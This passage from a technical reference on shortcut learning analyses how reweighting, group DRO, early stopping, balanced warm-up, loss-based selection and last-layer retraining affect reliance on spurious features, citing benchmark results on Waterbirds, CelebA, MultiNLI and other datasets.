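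Part of the effect of a larger step size may be faster progress along the same path. In the four-point dataset with p = 0.9, 10,000 steps of size 0.001 reach t = 10, where the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight is 0.46, while 10,000 steps of size 0.1 reach t = 1,000, where the ratio is 0.17. Both runs approach the same max-margin classifier. In a nonlinear network, a large step may also move the weights towards a different solution.

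A fair comparison of optimisers must therefore tune each one's learning rate. Vasudeva and colleagues did this for the large-batch runs on the four benchmarks, but for the joined pictures they report a single initial rate for each optimiser, 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. Barsbey and colleagues tested the same network, a ResNet-18, on a ten-class version of these pictures with SGD rates from about 0.001 to 0.1. Higher rates tended to give better accuracy. Since 0.001 is at the low end of that range, some of Adam's 14-point lead on the joined pictures may come from a poorly chosen learning rate for SGD.

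## Benchmark runs and remedies that depend on when training stops

Most remedies for shortcut learning make assumptions about how training proceeds or the solution it approaches. They may assume that extra weight on minority examples still matters when training ends, that a network learns the spurious feature first, or that the finished network contains the core feature. Benchmarks such as Waterbirds test these assumptions, though often weakly.

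### Reweighting and the limit

The simplest remedy multiplies each example's loss by a weight that is larger for rare examples. On separable data, this leaves the limit solution unchanged. With the exponential loss, an example with weight c and signed score u contributes c e^(−u) = e^(−(u − ln c)) to the loss, so the weight acts like subtracting ln c from the score. A weight of 100 lowers the score by 4.6, which matters a great deal when all scores are near zero. But the scores grow without bound during training, so a fixed shift eventually has no effect on the classifier's direction.

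Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove this for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent with a fixed step size. After t steps, the gap between the current direction and the max-margin direction is at most a constant times

(ln n + D(s‖c) + M) / (γ ln t).

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the largest possible margin, and M limits how unequal the weights can be. The vector s gives each example's share in the max-margin solution, which is zero for all examples except support vectors. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights c, scaled to sum to 1, are from s. The weights can therefore change how close the classifier is to its limit at a given step, but not the limit itself or the 1/ln t rate. If no linear classifier fits every example, however, the final solution depends on the weights.

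In the four-point dataset, weighting the groups equally replaces p and 1 − p with one half in the equations for the weights a and b. Both scores, a + b and a − b, then equal ln(1 + t), so the spurious weight b is zero at every step.

The result differs in the two-number dataset, where the minority's core feature is m times as strong as the majority's. Equal group weights still make the initial gradient on the spurious weight zero. But minority scores grow faster, so the minority's contribution to the gradient shrinks sooner and the spurious weight starts to grow. The table gives the ratio b/a for m = 2 and p = 0.9, using gradient flow on the exponential loss from zero weights (this reference's own calculation).

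| Time t | Unweighted | Equal group weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model classifies a new cow on sand correctly only if the cow's core value is above b/a. Longer training lowers that threshold when the model is trained without weights and raises it when the model is trained with equal group weights, so reweighting works best in this example when training stops early.

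Xu and colleagues suggest giving larger weights to examples close to the boundary because this can speed up convergence, but faster convergence does not necessarily make a model more robust. For m = 2, the shares in the max-margin solution are 80% for the majority and 20% for the minority. Using these shares as group weights makes b/a equal 0.5 from the first step, so the model relies on the background as much at the start as in the limit.

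### Class weights in neural networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weights also fades in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most weightings gave about the same result as no weighting. The results began to converge long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy.

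For an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks with the same weighting but different random starts. The comparison slightly favours the first figure because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting before comparing them.

An ℓ2 penalty (weight decay) preserved part of the effect of the class weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton's explanation is that the penalty keeps the network's weights too small for the support vectors to dominate the loss, whereas dropout doesn't limit their growth. Class weights still affected a ResNet after 1,000 epochs, but only with batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain this result.

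Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect that reweighting could not undo. This fits the theory, since removing examples can remove support vectors and so change the solution that training converges to. All these experiments weighted examples by class. They show that the effect of weights can fade, but they do not measure reliance on a spurious feature.

### Group DRO with and without early stopping

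Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. In Sagawa and colleagues' version, each group has a weight that increases with its current loss. The algorithm updates the weight of the sampled group, rescales all the weights so they add up to 1, and then takes a training step.

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so it nearly minimizes both the average loss, which ordinary training targets, and the worst-group loss, which group DRO targets. Group DRO should therefore have little advantage over ordinary training when a large network trains for long enough. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with ordinary training first and group DRO second.

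| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, standard settings | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | not reported |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

The long runs lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The short runs lasted one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI, where a stronger penalty did not help.

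After long training, group DRO had no clear advantage on CelebA or MultiNLI, but it was still 17 percentage points ahead on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe the results on all three datasets as similar. The advantage on Waterbirds may have lasted because the ResNets used batch normalisation and a weak ℓ2 penalty, both of which preserved the effect of class weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

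Early stopping helped only with group DRO. On Waterbirds, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% after one epoch and 60.0% after 300, while group DRO fell from 86.0% to 76.9%. CelebA shows the same pattern. In the two-number dataset, the effect of longer training also reverses when the groups are weighted equally, although that linear example cannot establish the cause in a ResNet.

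With a strong penalty, neither ordinary training nor group DRO could fit every training image, so the objective determined which images the network got wrong. On Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% for ordinary training and 97.5% for group DRO. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that the weights affect the final solution when a linear classifier cannot separate the data.

The model fitted the smallest group but still did not generalise well on it. With group DRO and the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This gave small groups more weight in training and raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

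They also compared group DRO with sampling every group equally often, which amounts to fixing the group weights. For each method, they chose the penalty and stopping epoch that gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. Equal sampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

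Choosing the stopping epoch was easier on Waterbirds than it would usually be, because the validation set has a larger share of the rare combinations of bird and background than the training set does. Half the validation images of each bird type have a water background and half have a land background.

### Finding the minority in the first epochs

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. If a network learns the background first, its early mistakes could replace those labels. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains an ordinary model with regularisation, collects the examples it misclassifies, and gives them extra weight when training a second model. The length of the first run matters because a network that has reached 99.9% training accuracy in every group makes too few mistakes to identify the minority examples.

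Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give a theoretical reason to look for spurious biases early in training. In their data model, each input is the sum of a core vector v_c, a spurious vector v_s and noise, and the feature vectors are perpendicular to one another. They train a wide two-layer network with squared loss and use an earlier result that such a network behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training.

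For two classes of equal size, their Theorem 4.1 gives contributions to the output that grow in proportion to

‖v_c‖² t for the core feature and (2p − 1)‖v_s‖² t for the spurious feature,

apart from small errors. The factor 2p − 1 is also the first push on the spurious weight in the four-point dataset. In majority examples the two contributions add up, while in minority examples the spurious one counts against the core one. The outputs of the two groups therefore move apart, and a corollary shows that they become separable for nearly all examples if the majority is large enough relative to the minority and the noise.

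By this reference's reading, the formulas allow the majority and minority outputs to separate even when the core feature contributes more than the spurious one. If the two vectors have equal length and p = 0.95, the majority's average output is proportional to 1.9 and the minority's to 0.1. The average minority example is therefore classified correctly, so a method that looks for mistakes could miss much of the minority. Clustering the outputs within each class could still find it if the noise is small. Clustering needs a weaker assumption than *Just Train Twice* because the spurious feature doesn't have to dominate.

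Their Theorem 4.3 describes a later point, after a number of steps of order d ln d/η, where d is the number of input dimensions and η the step size. By then the nearly linear phase has converged. Let R_s and R_c be the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and core features, meaning the size of each feature's noise relative to its strength. The core contribution to the output for a majority example is at most

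√2 R_s/R_c

plus small terms. At R_s/R_c = 0.1 this is 0.14, compared with a target output of 1 or −1. The theorem requires the minority's share of the data to shrink as the dataset grows, and it does not cover the later phase in which the network learns more complex functions.

Yang and colleagues argue, without proving it, that the reliance then persists, because the majority already has almost no loss and the network memorises the small minority. The networks in *Complexity Matters* did eventually learn the core feature when given unlimited new examples.

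SPARE trains a network for one or two epochs on the main benchmarks, clusters the outputs within each class, and samples examples from small clusters more often. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA. In the same comparison, *Just Train Twice* reached 83.1% and 81.5%, and ordinary training reached 62.6% and 47.7%.

For a ResNet-50 without pretrained weights, the clusters took longer to form. Yang and colleagues examined clusters from epoch 8 on a nine-class version of ImageNet. They found that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. SPARE raised accuracy on the frog minority from 80.8% to 92.3%. All the results for this group are multiples of 1/26 after rounding, so it may contain only 26 test images, in which case the gain is three images.

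### Starting from balanced data

Another approach keeps the network from learning the spurious feature. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analyse a two-layer convolutional network whose neurons cube their inputs. Each image has a core patch of strength β_c, a spurious patch of strength β_s and a noise patch, in any order.

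Let x be a neuron's alignment with one of the features. Early in training, both alignments follow an equation of the form

x(t+1) = x(t) + ηAx(t)².

Up to logarithmic factors, A is at least β_s³(2p − 1) for the spurious feature and at most β_c³ for the core feature. In continuous time, each alignment is x₀/(1 − Ax₀t), where x₀ is its starting value and t is now the number of steps times the step size. It grows slowly at first, then shoots up as t approaches 1/(Ax₀). If both alignments start at the same value and A is twice as large for the spurious feature, the core alignment has only doubled by the time the spurious one shoots up.

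Deng and colleagues conclude that the network learns the spurious feature first if β_s³(2p − 1) > β_c³. At p = 0.95, this requires the spurious feature to be only about 4% stronger than the core feature. Their Theorem 2.2 shows that after on the order of 1/(ηβ_s³σ₀) steps, where σ₀ sets the size of the initial weights, the network has learned the spurious feature and its alignment with the core feature is still close to its starting value. The theorem does not cover training beyond that point.

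When the groups are balanced, the majority and minority gradients for the spurious feature cancel at the start of training. Deng and colleagues therefore begin with a subset that has the same number of examples from every group (56 images per group for Waterbirds), then gradually add the remaining data. This method, which they call progressive data expansion, requires group labels for the training data. The table gives their worst-group accuracies in percent.

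| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.0 | 45.0 | 58.2 |
| Balanced subset only | 86.9 | 86.1 | 64.7 |
| Group DRO | 86.7 | 86.3 | 69.4 |
| Progressive expansion, after warm-up | 86.0 | 87.8 | 67.7 |
| Progressive expansion, final | 90.3 | 91.0 | 71.5 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training was already present after the warm-up on balanced data. Deng and colleagues attribute the later stage's success to momentum, a running average of past gradients that keeps pushing the network towards the core feature. They tested this by resetting the momentum after the warm-up. On synthetic data with p = 0.98, worst-group accuracy was 93.0% when the momentum was kept and 92.5% when it was reset. Adding all the remaining data at once had a much larger effect, reducing accuracy to 74.2% even when the momentum was kept. On Waterbirds, however,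 accuracy fell quickly after a reset, so momentum may matter more there.

A balanced start can delay reliance on the spurious feature even without momentum. Suppose gradient flow on the four-point dataset trains with equal groups until time t₀ and then switches to p = 0.9. By this reference's calculation, the spurious weight then rises from zero towards 1.10, the same final value as without a warm-up. It gets halfway 1.67(1 + t₀) units of time after the switch, which is about 18 units for t₀ = 10 and about 1,700 for t₀ = 1,000. The warm-up helps in this example only if training stops before the spurious weight has grown. Deng and colleagues also used validation data to select the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy.

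### Selecting examples by their losses

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, from June 2026, states a similar condition for simplicity bias:

β_s(2p − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the features. The paper leaves the measure of strength open, so the threshold is not directly comparable with the one in Deng and colleagues' cubic network.

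Under this condition, the paper's Theorem 1 shows that, for an initial period, the expected signed score is positive for majority examples and negative for minority ones. The loss at that expected score is therefore below ln 2 for the majority and above it for the minority, where ln 2 is the loss of a network that assigns equal probability to both labels. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel approximation, and the theorem does not specify how long the period lasts.

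The method first trains a network to rely on the spurious feature by giving extra weight to the lowest-loss examples after each epoch. It then trains a second network whose loss includes the frozen first network's predictions, which pushes the second towards the core feature. Each example's score for a network is its average loss over that network's training run. Because the score covers the whole run, it should depend less on the choice of stopping epoch than a list of mistakes does.

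A new network trains in the ordinary way on 10% of the training data, chosen using the scores. The table compares its worst-group accuracy, in percent, with that of three alternatives. MetaShift contains photographs of subjects in different contexts, and UrbanCars-B contains images of urban and country cars with misleading backgrounds and objects.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
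|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, balanced by class | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Random 10%, balanced by group | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| 10% chosen by the two scores | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, the balanced random subset did about as well as the scores, so balance alone could account for most of the gain. The score-based method is still useful in practice because, unlike the balanced subset, it does not require group labels. On the coloured digits and MetaShift, the scores did better, though the balanced subset's results on the digits varied widely between runs.

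### Features in the finished network

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting in 2022. After ordinary training finishes, the method freezes the network and fits a new output layer on group-balanced data. It assumes that the network has already learned the core feature.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the results support this assumption. Deng and colleagues cite worst-group accuracies of 90.2% and 80.7% when the new layer is fitted on training data, far above those from ordinary training. But these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have contained features of birds and faces before the run began. The results show that such features were available at the end of training, but they don't show that the network learned them during the run.

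The retraining data also matter. On CivilComments, the method reached only 58.0% when the output layer was retrained on training data, about the same as ordinary training, but 70.1% with validation data. The network had therefore probably already learned the features it needed. Retraining on training data may have worked less well because the network had memorised the minority examples, so a new output layer could fit them without using the core feature.

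Nguyen (2022) avoids this reuse in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* by training the network on one part of the data and its final classifier on another. He reports that the method compares favourably with group DRO and *Just Train Twice*, and notes that group DRO can overfit small groups without strong regularisation.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison on UrbanCars, last-layer retraining reached 44.5% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for ordinary training and 75.2% for group DRO. The core feature may be missing from the last layer in this task, or a linear output layer may be unable to separate it from two spurious features. Both explanations are consistent with these accuracies.

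In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, Murali, Puli and colleagues looked at earlier layers instead, using prediction depth, which measures how early in the network an example's final prediction can be read from the activations. They report that potential shortcuts are easy features that the first layers learn early in training, and that the usual accuracy plots are not enough to detect them. They also found that a spurious feature becomes a shortcut only if it is easier than the core feature. This agrees with the strength conditions above, although prediction depth and feature strength measure different things.

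### Fine-tuned language models

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on the training data rose from 78.6% in the three-epoch run to 99.9% in the 20-epoch run, but on test data it hardly changed, from 66.0% to 65.7%. With longer training, the model fitted more minority examples without improving on new ones, which suggests memorisation. On Waterbirds, by contrast, longer ordinary training substantially improved worst-group test accuracy.

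The comparison covers only two training lengths, so test accuracy could have risen and fallen in between. It does show that group DRO's advantage was temporary, since worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 66.4% over the same interval.

Byrd and Lipton observed a slower change when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme class weights, the share of test pairs that the model labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so a normal run stops while the class weights still have a strong effect. However, Byrd and Lipton's task had no designated spurious feature, and neither experiment shows how newer and larger language models behave.

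### Why success does not prove the assumption

On Waterbirds, remedies with very different assumptions about timing all reach worst-group accuracies between 90% and 93%. SPARE identifies the minority after two epochs, progressive expansion starts with balanced data, and last-layer retraining begins after ordinary training ends. Their similar scores suggest that accuracy doesn't depend mainly on any one account of timing. All three methods do, however, give the minority more influence.

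The later stage of a method, such as resampling the groups, may also contribute more than the stage that uses early training to identify them. When Yang and colleagues combined the groups found by SPARE with the upsampling from *Just Train Twice*, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2%, about 3 points higher than for *Just Train Twice* with its own groups. Replacing the upsampling with SPARE's own sampling raised it by another 5.4 points, to 91.6%.

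Differences in tuning can have even larger effects. With class balancing alone, Yang and colleagues report 62.8% on Waterbirds, while the memorisation-guided paper reports 81.2%. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) notes earlier evidence that balancing the classes can improve group robustness, but Yang and colleagues saw almost no gain from balancing on Waterbirds and a small loss on CelebA. An improvement over a weak baseline may therefore come from better settings, including a better stopping epoch, rather than from the method's assumed mechanism.

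Yang and colleagues report a stronger test of *Just Train Twice*, in which only the first model's training time changes. The test uses UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are spurious. When the first model trained for one epoch, the final model lost 8.1 points of accuracy on cars with an unusual background and 13.3 on cars with an unusual object. When the first model trained for two epochs, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points, so the background replaced the object as the more harmful shortcut.
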